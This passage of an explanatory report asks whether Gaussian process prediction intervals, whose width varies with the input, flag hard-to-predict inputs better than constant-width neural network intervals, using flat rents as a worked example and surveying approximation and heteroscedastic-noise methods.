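# Input-Dependent Prediction Intervals from Gaussian Processes, and Whether They Flag Hard Inputs Better than Constant-Width Neural Network Intervals

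## Prediction intervals and what makes an input hard

In regression, a model learns from past examples to predict a number, such as the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area and number of rooms. A prediction interval adds a lower and an upper limit, which should contain the true outcome between them with a given probability, often 95%. Some methods give every input an interval of the same width. Others let the width change with the input, which is meant to give wider intervals to the predictions most likely to be far off. People who want such a warning often turn to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and contrast them with neural networks, which in their plain form return only a number.

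Flats are a convenient example because ordinary ones far outnumber unusual ones. Among the Berlin flats in *Integrating Floor Plans into Hedonic Models for Rent Price Appraisal* (2021), the median floor area is 67 square metres and the median rent is €720 a month. Most have two or three rooms, but the sample includes flats with up to six rooms and floor areas up to 178 square metres. Suppose a model predicts a monthly rent of €720 for a two-room flat of 67 square metres and €1,800 for a six-room flat of 170 square metres. The intervals below are illustrative, not estimates from the Berlin data.

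| Flat | Predicted rent | Constant-width 95% interval | Input-dependent 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 m², two rooms | €720 | €420 to €1,020 | €465 to €975 |
| 170 m², six rooms | €1,800 | €1,500 to €2,100 | €1,210 to €2,390 |

The constant-width interval extends €300 either way for both flats. The input-dependent interval is somewhat narrower for the ordinary flat and almost twice as wide for the large one.

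### Coverage and width

The width of an interval is its upper limit minus its lower limit. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, write the requirement as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new input, Y its outcome, C(X) the interval, and α the share of misses the user will tolerate (0.05 for a 95% interval). The probability averages over all the inputs that might come up, and statisticians call this marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is a stricter demand. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define it, the same inequality has to hold with X fixed at a particular x, for almost every x.

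In the rent example, suppose that actual rents follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the predictions, with a standard deviation of €130 for ordinary flats and €300 for large ones, and that one flat in ten is large. An interval of ±€300 then contains the rent of about 98% of the ordinary flats and 68% of the large ones. Over all flats that comes to 95%, so the constant-width intervals pass a test of marginal coverage even though nearly a third of the large flats fall outside them. The input-dependent intervals reach 95% in both groups, because each extends 1.96 of its own standard deviations either way. Their average width is only slightly smaller, about €576 against €600, but they are narrower for ordinary flats and wider for large ones.

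A constant width is usually set by holding some examples aside, measuring the model's absolute errors on them, and taking roughly the 95th percentile of those errors as the half-width. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) points out that this assumes an equal spread of errors at every input, which often fails in practice. When it fails badly, varying the widths can make the intervals much shorter. Romano and colleagues simulated data with strongly uneven noise and aimed for 90% coverage. The constant-width intervals had a length of 2.91 and covered 91.4% of outcomes, while their own method's input-dependent intervals averaged 1.99 and covered 91.1%. But another method with varying widths averaged 2.86 on the same data, hardly shorter than the constant width, so the widths have to vary in the right places to help much.

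We cannot check coverage one input at a time, because each flat has only one rent. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, note that the standard coverage test measures only marginal coverage, and that no method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data.

### Single outcomes and averages

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for the mean. The confidence interval concerns what flats of this kind rent for on average. The prediction interval concerns what this particular flat will rent for. A course page, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, gives both formulas for a straight-line fit. The prediction interval at input x is

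ŷ ± t × √( MSE × [ 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ] )

where ŷ is the prediction, t a multiplier of about 2, n the number of training examples, x̄ their average input, and MSE the mean squared error of the fit, which estimates the variance of the noise. The confidence interval is the same expression without the 1. That 1 stands for the scatter of individual flats around the average. At the average input, more data can shrink the confidence interval towards nothing, while the prediction interval never gets narrower than the noise allows.

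The last term makes even this textbook interval depend on the input, because it grows as x moves away from x̄. This effect shrinks as the sample grows. Floor areas in the Berlin data have a mean of 71 square metres and a standard deviation of 26. With 20 such flats, the standard error of a prediction at 170 square metres is about a third larger than the standard deviation of the noise. With 2,000 flats it is less than half of one per cent larger, so the interval's width is practically constant. The formula also assumes that the relationship is linear and that the noise is equal at every input. If large flats vary more in rent than small ones, the interval will be too narrow for the large ones, however many flats are in the sample.

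### Why the model's error is large at some inputs

A hard input is one on which the model's expected error is large, whatever the cause. The actual error on a hard input can still be small, since a large flat can happen to rent for exactly the predicted amount. With the standard deviations above, a randomly drawn ordinary flat will have a bigger error than a randomly drawn large flat about one time in four. Even perfect interval widths therefore cannot rank individual errors perfectly.

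For squared error, the expected error at an input is a sum:

expected squared error = noise variance + variance of the prediction + bias²

The noise variance is the scatter of outcomes around their true average at a given input. The variance of the prediction is how much the model's prediction would vary across different training samples and random starts. Bias is the gap between the true average and the model's average prediction over those samples and starts. An input can be hard because outcomes there are noisy, because the training data contain few similar cases, or because the model has the wrong form there.

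Rents are noisy, even among flats of the same size. R-universe, a repository for the statistical language R, lists individual flats from the survey behind Munich's 2003 rent index, a sample of 2,053 according to R Documentation's *Data for the Rent Index 2003 in Munich, Germany*. Two of the flats measure exactly 65 square metres, but one rents for €716 and the other for €554. A single prediction for both must miss at least one by €80 or more, even if it is the true average for flats of that size. In the 1999 Munich survey of 3,082 flats, *A New Generalized Birnbaum-Saunders Regression Model* (2026) finds that rents vary more as floor area grows. *Using the Softplus Function to Construct Alternative Link Functions* (2021) calls a linear model with constant variance inappropriate for Munich rents for the same reason.

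The rent of a six-room flat of 170 square metres may be hard to predict for a different reason. If the training data contain only a handful of flats like it, many curves will fit the ordinary flats about equally well but predict different rents for the large one. Training on the rents of more large flats would rule out some of these curves.

These two situations illustrate the two standard kinds of uncertainty. Noise uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread in the outcome that would remain even if the true function were known. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the function itself, which more data near the input would reduce. Haußmann and colleagues combine them through the law of total variance, under which the variance of a new outcome equals the average noise variance plus the variance among the predictions of all the functions still plausible given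 the data. If the large flat has noise of €240 and model uncertainty of €180, both as standard deviations, they must be squared before adding, so the total is √(240² + 180²) = €300. For the ordinary flat, €120 and €50 give €130. Unlimited data on large flats could narrow the 95% interval for the large flat only from ±€588 to ±€470, because the noise would remain.

How much counts as noise depends on what information the model has. Besides the two Munich flats of 65 square metres, R-universe lists one of 63 square metres at €528 and one of 68 at €741. The four rents look erratic when compared by floor area alone, but they fall into pairs when grouped by number of rooms. The two-room flats rent for €716 and €741 and the three-room flats for €528 and €554, a difference of about €26 within each pair. Four flats are too few to support conclusions about Munich, but they show how adding an input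 variable can turn noise into variation that a model can learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more inputs also needs more data to fit, so it starts with more model uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise holds that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

A wrong model form is the hardest of these causes to measure. If rent per square metre falls for very large flats but the model is a straight line, more data of the same kind will not make the line fit the curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve the term "model uncertainty" for this case and consider it very difficult to quantify, because that would require expressing doubt about which family of models is right. They also suggest that the problem essentially disappears for very flexible models such as neural networks.

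Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, dispute how reassuring that is. Training on limited data requires some preference for simpler functions, which leaves a bias even when the network could represent the true function. They tested this on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but very noisy on the right. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that differ only in their random starts, with each network outputting both a prediction and a noise level. On the left, the networks made similar errors. Because they agreed with one another, the estimate of model uncertainty stayed low. Their errors instead raised the noise estimate, although the true noise there was close to zero.

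*Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply that deals with classification and defines bias differently, agrees that the spread of a well-calibrated model cannot contain bias, but argues that users can still trust such a model locally, where the calibration holds. The dispute matters less for flagging hard inputs, because an error attributed to the wrong source still widens the total interval. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation of a software library for physical simulation, makes use of this. Many simulations have no noise, since the same shape always produces the same flow, so whatever the model fits as "noise" shows where the model itself is wrong.

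A wide interval therefore means different things under different methods. A constant width computed from past errors averages over every cause of error. A Gaussian process's interval widens far from the training inputs, and the standard form adds the same noise everywhere. A network that outputs a noise level gives wider intervals where the training outcomes lay far from its predictions, whether through noise or bias. But NVIDIA warns that such a network can be confidently wrong far from its training data, and that the disagreement within an ensemble need not grow there either. Which methods a trial favours will depend on whether most of its hard inputs are noisy or unfamiliar.

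### Two questions in one claim

This report examines the claim that the input-dependent intervals of a Gaussian process flag hard inputs better than constant-width intervals around a neural network's predictions. The practitioner's case, as NVIDIA gives it, is that a typical network returns a prediction for any input with no estimate of how far to trust it, while the variance of a Gaussian process grows with distance from its training data. This comparison changes both the kind of width and the kind of model, but a Gaussian process can also be given constant-width intervals, and a network can be trained to supply varying ones. There are therefore two questions to answer, whether varying widths flag hard inputs better than constant widths, and whether a Gaussian process flags them better than a neural network when both have varying widths.

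Constant-width intervals cannot identify hard inputs by width alone, because every input has the same width. If a letting agency sends a flat to a human valuer whenever its interval is wider than some limit, it will send either every flat or none. Outperforming constant-width intervals at ranking inputs by likely error therefore shows only that a Gaussian process's widths are better than no ranking. Constant-width intervals can still help when the agency only needs to know whether a rent exceeds €1,000, since it can set aside the flats whose intervals include that figure. But this rule selects flats by their predicted rent, not by their expected error.

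Intervals of varying width do not necessarily flag hard inputs. Widths that varied at random would identify them no better than chance, and widths that were narrow where errors are large would do worse. Hardness depends on the model as well as the input, since a flat that a straight line fits poorly may be easy for a neural network to predict. A fair test must therefore compare each model's widths with that model's own errors. The open questions are how well varying widths identify hard inputs, and whether neural networks can produce such widths as well as Gaussian processes do.

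## How a Gaussian process computes an interval

Gaussian process regression began in mining. The South African engineer Danie Krige estimated gold grades from samples in a few boreholes, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron developed the theory and named it kriging. The *Regression* chapter of the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), traces the mathematics further back, to work on time series in the 1940s. According to *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (Vanhatalo, Riihimäki and colleagues, 2012), machine-learning researchers later rediscovered the method as an alternative to neural networks. The calculation for flats is the same as for boreholes, but uses floor area and number of rooms instead of map coordinates.

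### A distribution over functions

Let f be the unknown function, such as the average rent at each floor area. Before using any data, the method assigns a probability distribution, called the prior, to the possible shapes of f. Nobody can list a probability for every curve, so a Gaussian process defines the prior by specifying that the values of f at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Modellers usually subtract the average outcome from the data and then set the mean of each value to zero. The kernel gives the covariance between each pair of values.

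A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

The signal variance s² is the variance of f at any single input before any data are observed. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly two function values become unrelated as their inputs move apart. Their correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. With a length scale of 20 square metres, the average rents at 65 and 68 square metres have a correlation of 0.99, while the average rent at 67 square metres gives practically no information about the average at 170. With the Matérn kernels, another popular family, correlation also falls with distance, but the functions can be rougher.

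Each input variable can have its own length scale, so a difference of two rooms may count as large and a difference of two square metres as almost nothing. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that two well-known software packages have no default kernel because the choice of kernel almost entirely determines how a Gaussian process generalises.

The standard model then adds noise. Each observed outcome is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is normal with mean zero and the same variance σ² at every input.

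### From the prior to the interval

The training data narrow the prior down to the posterior, the distribution over functions that remains plausible. Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing this as drawing many functions from the prior and throwing away those that disagree with the observations. Because everything is normal, two formulas give the result without any drawing. At a new input x, the posterior mean and variance of f are

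m(x) = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

Here y is the column of n observed outcomes, and K is the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. The column c holds the kernel values between the new input and each training input. I is the identity matrix, so adding σ²I to K adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry. The raised T turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse.

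The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. The variance is the prior variance k(x, x), which is s² for the squared exponential kernel, minus a term for the information the training data provide about f at x. Training inputs close to x have large entries in c and so reduce the variance most.

The posterior variance v(x) covers only model uncertainty. A new outcome also has noise, so the 95% prediction interval is

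m(x) ± 1.96 √( v(x) + σ² )

Leaving out σ² gives an interval for the average rent of such flats, which is the same mistake as leaving out the 1 in the straight-line formula. The mistake is easy to make because the textbook's algorithm returns only v(x), so the user has to add σ².

### An example with two training points

Take training inputs at 0 and 1, a length scale of 1, a signal variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so that σ² = 0.01. The kernel value between the two training inputs is exp(−0.5) = 0.6065. The matrix K + σ²I therefore has 1.01 in both diagonal positions and 0.6065 in the other two. If p and q are the kernel values between the new input and the two training inputs, inverting this matrix gives

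v(x) = 1 − [ 1.01 (p² + q²) − 2 × 0.6065 × p × q ] / ( 1.01² − 0.6065² )

At x = 0.5, both training inputs are half a unit away, so p and q both equal exp(−0.125) = 0.8825. The subtracted term is 0.9635 and v is 0.0365. Adding the noise gives 0.0465. The square root of that is 0.216, so the half-width is 1.96 × 0.216 = 0.42.

At x = 3, the distances to the two observations are 3 and 2, so p = exp(−4.5) = 0.0111 and q = exp(−2) = 0.1353. The subtracted term is 0.026, so v = 0.974. Adding the noise gives a variance of 0.984, a standard deviation of 0.992, and a half-width of 1.94, compared with 1.97 if there were no data. The two observations remove 96% of the prior variance midway between them but less than 3% at x = 3.

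### The observed outcomes do not affect the width

The calculation of both half-widths made no use of the outcomes at 0 and 1. The column y appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. Two very different pairs of outcomes show the effect:

| Outcomes at 0 and 1 | 95% interval at x = 0.5 | 95% interval at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.97 | −1.87 to 2.02 |
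| −2 and 2 | −0.42 to 0.42 | −1.33 to 2.56 |

In the second row, the function climbs four units over a distance of one, which makes a prediction halfway up that slope much riskier. The intervals move, but their widths stay exactly the same. Rasmussen and Williams note that this lack of change in width is a property of the normal distribution, so it holds for any kernel and any number of training points once the settings are fixed.

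Local differences in noise don't change the widths either. Suppose ten large flats differ widely in rent and ten ordinary flats hardly differ, but floor areas are spaced the same way in both groups. Apart from edge effects, the Gaussian process gives both groups the same widths. To give the noisy group wider intervals, the model needs a noise level that varies with the input, as described in the next section. Width in the standard model therefore measures distance from the training data, as defined by the kernel, rather than local noise or misfit.

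The same limitation affects experiment planning with Gaussian processes, where a common rule is to measure next wherever the posterior variance is largest. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that with fixed settings this rule gives the same sequence of experiments whatever the results are. They tested variance-based rules on a sphere, which has no edges, and the choices closely matched those of a purely geometric rule that picks the point farthest from all previous ones. Refitting the settings after every measurement changed little. *GP-Recipe* (2025), which applies Gaussian processes to numerical simulation, likewise finds that only grid spacing and kernel settings determine the variance. It suggests scaling the uncertainty by the local gradient of the data, so that intervals would widen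 at a shock wave.

The interval's width depends on where all the training inputs lie, not only on the distance to the nearest one. In the two-point example, x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 are both half a unit from the nearest observation, but the half-width is 0.82 at the first and 0.42 at the second, because x = 0.5 has data on both sides. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) shows that missing data on one side raises the variance along the edges of the input range. The effect grows with the number of input variables, since a corner lacks neighbours on one side in every dimension. The paper treats this as a distortion. For flagging hard inputs it is only partly a distortion, because predictions at the edge do rest on less data, but the width rises there whether or not the function is hard to predict.

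Where training data are plentiful, v(x) shrinks towards zero, leaving only the noise term. With the settings of the example, ten measurements at a single input reduce the half-width there to 0.206. A hundred reduce it to 0.197, so ten times as much data narrows the interval by only about 4%. The half-width can never fall below 1.96 × 0.1 = 0.196. A Gaussian process with constant noise would therefore produce intervals of nearly constant width for the ordinary Berlin flats, and its widths could separate only the unusual flats from the rest.

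If the true function were a random draw from the prior, with the right settings and constant noise, the predictive variance v(x) + σ² would equal the expected squared error at x, and no other widths could rank inputs better. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a worst-case version of this result. The predictive variance at an input equals the largest possible squared error there among all data-generating functions up to a fixed size, where the kernel and the noise determine how size is measured. Both results depend on the kernel describing the function well everywhere, so the quality of the widths depends on the settings.

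### How the data set the length scale and the noise

Outcomes do influence the widths in one indirect way, because modellers rarely know s², ℓ and σ² in advance and fit them to the data. The usual method is to choose the settings under which the observed outcomes would have been most probable. That probability density is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

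The first term measures fit, and is very negative when the outcomes would be surprising under the settings. The second term penalizes flexibility. It contains the determinant of the matrix, written between vertical bars, which is larger for models that spread their probability over many different data sets. The third term is a constant. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, illustrates the balance between fit and flexibility with an example in which a short enough length scale makes the curve pass almost exactly through every data point, but a longer one gives a higher marginal likelihood.

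The two-point example shows how outcomes can affect the interval through the choice of length scale. With the other settings fixed, the outcomes 0.4 and 0.6 have a log marginal likelihood of −1.80 at a length scale of 1 and −2.10 at 0.3, which slightly favors the longer scale. For the outcomes −2 and 2, the values are −11.5 and −5.8, so the shorter scale makes those outcomes about 300 times more probable. Switching to the shorter scale raises the half-width at x = 0.5 from 0.42 to 1.85. The steep slope between the outcomes therefore widens the interval, but only by changing the length scale, which applies at every input.

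A single length scale applies to the whole input range. Jarl and colleagues note that if a function is steep in one region and flat in another, refitting adjusts the variance globally and often cannot give each region the resolution it needs. A compromise length scale makes the intervals too narrow between data points in the steep region and too wide in the flat one, which is the opposite of what is needed to find large errors.

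When the length scale is wrong, all the widths go wrong together. With the other settings held fixed, the half-widths in the example are:

| Length scale | Half-width at x = 0.5 | Half-width at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

With a length scale of 0.3, the model is highly uncertain in almost every gap between data points, so the two interval widths barely differ. With a length scale of 3, it is much more certain away from the data, and the interval at x = 3 is less than half as wide as under the original setting.

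In practice the noise estimate shifts as well. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length scale of 1, a signal standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at a wrong value and fitted the other two settings. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 because the function was flexible enough to pass through every point. The intervals were tight at the data and widened rapidly between them. With a length scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 because the function varied too slowly to follow most of the real variation, which was counted as noise instead. That makes the half-width at least 1.74 everywhere, nearly nine times the half-width due to the true noise alone, and most of the difference between inputs disappears. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative.

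Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, shows that the marginal likelihood can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different explanation of the same data, such as a wiggly function with little noise or a smooth one with a lot. Software that finds the nearest peak may therefore return quite different interval widths depending on its starting values. Williams also describes cross-validation, which predicts each training outcome from all the others, and expects it to be more reliable when the model's assumptions are false. On 44,484 measurements from a robot arm, the two criteria led to similar accuracy, and the marginal likelihood was quicker to optimise.

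Another remedy is to average the predictions over many plausible settings instead of using only the best ones, as the toolbox of Vanhatalo and colleagues allows. The resulting variance includes the differences between the means predicted under different settings. Those means depend on the observed outcomes, y, so the outcomes can now widen the interval more at one input than at another. Most users still fit a single set of values. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, warns that a 95% interval from wrong settings may contain far fewer than 95% of outcomes, and the section on coverage reports measurements of this.

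### Computing cost and what the approximations do to the width

The formulas use an n × n matrix. The usual algorithm factorises it in about n³/6 operations, so doubling the training data multiplies the work by eight, and fitting the settings repeats the factorisation many times. Storage grows with n². For the robot arm data, the matrix has about two billion entries, or 16 gigabytes at standard precision. For 1.8 million training points, it would need 26 terabytes.

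The width also takes more computation than the prediction. After the factorisation, a new mean takes about n multiplications, while a new variance takes about n²/2. *Vecchia-Inducing-Points Full-Scale Approximations for Gaussian Processes* (2025) combines two approximations, one that relates each point to a few neighbours and one that summarises the data through a small set of inputs. It reports that variances still take a lot of computation for large data sets, even with fast iterative solvers, so it estimates them by random simulation. These estimates are right on average, but each has some random error.

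Large data sets therefore need approximations, and an approximation that predicts well can still distort the interval widths. The simplest approximation is to train on a subset of the data. If the model's settings are held fixed, this can widen the intervals but never narrow them, because additional data never increase the posterior variance. The extra width appears near the discarded points, so an input similar to those points can get a wide interval, as if it were unfamiliar.

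Other methods keep all the data but describe the function through its values at m chosen inputs, the inducing points, with m much smaller than n. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) describes the older versions. The subset-of-regressors method replaces the kernel with a simpler one that passes all covariance through the inducing points. Far from those points, the simplified prior variance falls towards zero, and the interval shrinks with it. If the inducing points in the two-point example are the training inputs themselves, the half-width becomes 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 0.20 at x = 3, where the exact values are 0.42 and 1.94. The input farthest from the data now has the narrowest interval. The deterministic training conditional, a variant of this method, keeps the original prior variance at new inputs, which restores the exact widths in this example.

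Rasmussen and Williams tested the subset-of-regressors method on the robot arm data, with a subset of 4,096 cases. Its squared error was 1.1% of the variance of the outcomes, compared with 7.5% for linear regression, and its predictive distributions also scored better on average. Accuracy on such a test is weak evidence about the interval widths far from the training data, where this method performs worst.

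Later inducing-point methods can misjudge the noise. Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, compared two of them on a small one-dimensional data set. The fully independent training conditional (FITC) adds a correction to the variance that is zero at an inducing point and grows with distance from it. Because this correction can replace the noise term, the fitted noise fell to practically zero on 100 data points, while an exact Gaussian process estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274. FITC's predictions stayed reasonable, but the interval widths partly reflected where the optimiser had placed the inducing points. The variational free energy method tends to overestimate the noise, which raises the minimum width of every interval, although its predictions in the same test were very close to the exact ones.

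Stochastic variational Gaussian processes extend the variational approach to data sets too large for memory. Wenger and colleagues found that these models can be overconfident at an inducing point away from the training data, because they treat the point as if it were an observation. In their toy example, the posterior variance at such a point was close to zero. Such inducing points become more likely as the number of input variables grows, and an unfamiliar input near one would get a narrow interval.

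Another approach, the product-of-experts model, divides the data among many small Gaussian processes and combines their predictions. Each process's variance reflects only its own share of the data, so *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) reduces each variance to account for the rest. It does this cautiously because reducing the variances too much can make the predictions unstable.

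Wenger and colleagues' own method guarantees that, at fixed settings, the approximate variance is never smaller than the exact one. They trained it on 1.8 million points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The extra width represents the error from limited computation, so an interval can be wide because there are few data near an input or because the algorithm made little use of the nearby data.

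## Letting the noise level vary with the input

In the rent example, a standard Gaussian process gets the interval widths only partly right. Large flats have noise of €240 and model uncertainty of €180, while ordinary flats have €120 and €50. If one flat in ten is large, a single noise level fitted to all of them is about €137. Large flats still get wider intervals because their posterior variance is higher, but they get ±€443 when they need ±€588 for 95% coverage. Ordinary flats get ±€286 when ±€255 would be enough. To correct both widths, the model needs heteroscedastic noise, a noise level that changes with the input.

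### A second Gaussian process for the noise

Goldberg, Williams and Bishop (1997), in *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, keep the usual Gaussian process for the function f and add another for the noise:

y = f(x) + ε, where ε is normal with mean zero and variance r(x)

log r(x) = z(x), where z is a second Gaussian process

The second process models the logarithm of the noise variance because a variance must be positive, and r(x) = exp(z(x)) is positive for any z(x). It has its own kernel, so the noise can change faster or slower across the inputs than the function does. The model assumes the noise changes smoothly, so flats of 165 and 170 square metres should have similar noise.

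With known noise levels, the standard formulas hardly change. A diagonal matrix R, containing the noise variance at each training input, replaces σ²I, and the new input's own noise variance r(x) replaces σ² in the interval. Take the earlier example with training points at 0 and 1, and raise the noise standard deviation at 1 from 0.1 to 0.5:

| Noise at 0 and 1 | Half-width at x = 0 | Half-width at x = 1 | Weights of the two outcomes in the prediction at x = 0.5 |
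|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.63 and 0.40 |

The interval widens where the noise is high. Noisier outcomes also count for less in the prediction, so modelling the noise can improve the predictions themselves.

In practice the noise level at each training input is unknown. A correct prediction averages over all possible noise levels, weighted by their probability given the data. The prediction for any one set of levels is normal, but the average has no exact formula because the levels enter through an exponential inside an inverted matrix. The average is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so the multiplier 1.96 is also only approximate.

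Goldberg and colleagues approximated the average by random sampling, alternating between drawing a plausible curve given the noise levels and drawing plausible noise levels given the curve. They tested this on 60 points from a sine wave whose noise standard deviation rose from 0.5 at one end to 1.5 at the other, and the estimated noise followed the true noise closely. But the sampling was slow, and *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (Patil, Gramacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original sampler was barely feasible with about 100 data points.

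### The "most likely" method, step by step

Kersting, Plagemann and colleagues (2007), in *Most Likely Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression*, replace the average with a single set of noise levels, the most likely one. Their procedure needs only ordinary Gaussian process fits:

1. Fit a standard Gaussian process with constant noise.
2. Estimate the noise variance at each training input from the gap between the outcome and the prediction.
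3. Fit a second Gaussian process to the logarithms of these estimates.
4. Refit the first process, using the second one's smoothed predictions as the noise levels.
5. Return to step 2 with the refitted process, and stop when the results settle.

The second step is the most delicate, because one outcome per input says little about the spread there. The method draws a hundred or more simulated outcomes from the current predictive distribution at the input. It then takes half the squared difference between each simulated outcome and the real one, and averages. The halving is there because two independent draws with the same mean differ, in expected square, by twice their variance. With many draws, the estimate approaches

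½ × ( squared residual + current predictive variance )

Suppose the current predictive standard deviation for a flat is €200. If the prediction misses by €500, the new noise estimate is €381 as a standard deviation. If the prediction is exactly right, the estimate is €141, not zero. The current variance keeps a single residual from making the estimate extreme, and the smoothing in step 3 then pools the estimates from neighbouring flats.

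Kersting and colleagues compared the method with a standard Gaussian process on three synthetic data sets with uneven noise. The squared errors were practically the same, but the predictive distributions improved significantly on all three. The average negative log density of the test outcomes, which penalises intervals that are too narrow or too wide, fell from 1.57 to 1.46, from 1.66 to 1.37 and from 0.78 to 0.35. The last drop means the model assigned the test outcomes about 1.5 times as much probability density on average. On a simulated robot arm with eight inputs, the gain was only 0.03, or about 3% more density.

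### Larger data sets and recent gains

Liu, Ong and Cai (2018) report in *Large-scale Heteroscedastic Regression via Gaussian Process* that modelling the noise level with a second Gaussian process takes roughly twice the computation of a standard Gaussian process. They use variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to the unknown function and noise levels by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. They combined it with inducing points to handle data sets of up to two million points.

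Unlike the most likely method, the variational method accounts for uncertainty in the noise level. If the log noise variance at an input has mean μ and variance τ², the noise adds exp(μ + τ²/2) to the predictive variance. With τ = 0.7, that is 28% more than if the log noise variance were known to be μ. Liu and colleagues found that a version with one global set of inducing points could lose predictive accuracy while fitting the noise. Dividing the data into clusters, each with its own inducing points, worked better. *Gaussian Process Methods for Very Large Astrometric Data Sets*, a 2025 work on star measurements, uses a similar large-scale method and adds each measurement's known error variance to the learned noise variance, so the second process only has to model the remaining noise.

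*Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (Potter, Moran and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent gains. Its method alternates between estimating the function and estimating the noise, as Kersting's does, but replaces the second Gaussian process with a simpler smoother, applied to the logarithms of the squared residuals. For normal noise, the log of a squared residual is on average 1.27 below the log of the true variance, and the method corrects for this bias. Without the correction, and with no other adjustment, the estimated noise standard deviation would be only about 53% of the true one.

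The simulations had a known true spread at every input, so Potter and colleagues could measure how well the predicted spread followed it. These are the correlations between the two, as ranges over three degrees of smoothness:

| Simulated data | Constant noise | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| One input, 100 points | −0.11 to −0.08 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| One input, 1,000 points | −0.12 to −0.01 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
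| One input, 5,000 points | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.54 to 0.77 |
| Two inputs, 625 points | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Two inputs, 10,000 points | 0.00 | 0.77 to 0.84 |

The training points lay on regular grids, so distance from the data gave the constant-noise model almost no useful information. Letting the noise vary recovered most of the pattern. The drop at 5,000 points probably comes from the approximation, which related each point to only 20 neighbours however dense the data became. With two inputs and 10,000 points, the error in the estimated function also fell by 23% to 30%.

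The improvement barely showed in coverage. With one input and 1,000 points, the nominal 95% intervals of both models contained about 88% to 90% of the outcomes. The models were fitted to these same outcomes, so coverage of new outcomes may be lower. The design of the simulations favours varying noise, because uneven noise was the main reason some inputs were harder than others.

Potter and colleagues also used both models to find the energy at which the current peaked in plasma readings from a spacecraft instrument. Over about 12 hours of readings, the models chose different peaks at 21.5% of the time points. The noise model therefore affects which peak is chosen, but because the true peaks are unknown, the comparison doesn't show which choices were better.

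### Hidden inputs and changing kernels

Uneven scatter can arise because the model lacks an input variable, such as the number of rooms in the Munich example. In *Gaussian Process Regression with Heteroscedastic or Non-Gaussian Residuals*, Wang and Neal (2012) therefore add a hidden input w, drawn from a standard normal distribution for each observation, and fit a single Gaussian process to x and w together. The hidden input need not correspond to anything real. Outcomes scatter more widely at values of x where the function is steeper in w. If the function is curved in w, the scatter is skewed, which Goldberg's model cannot represent.

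Wang and Neal tested the model on four kinds of synthetic data, with one or three inputs and normal or skewed noise, using ten training sets of 100 points for each kind. Both the hidden-input model and Goldberg's gave better predictive distributions than a standard Gaussian process on all four. With normal noise, Goldberg's was generally slightly better than the hidden-input model. With three inputs and skewed noise, the average negative log density was 0.42 for the standard model, 0.32 for Goldberg's and 0.29 for the hidden-input model, which beat Goldberg's on nine of the ten training sets. However, the hidden-input model is slow to compute, because changing one observation's hidden value means factorising the whole covariance matrix again.

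Other models change the kernel across the input space. Tolvanen, Jylänki and Vehtari (2014), in *Approximate Inference for Nonstationary Heteroscedastic Gaussian process Regression*, let both the noise variance and the signal variance depend on the input, each through its own Gaussian process. The kernel becomes

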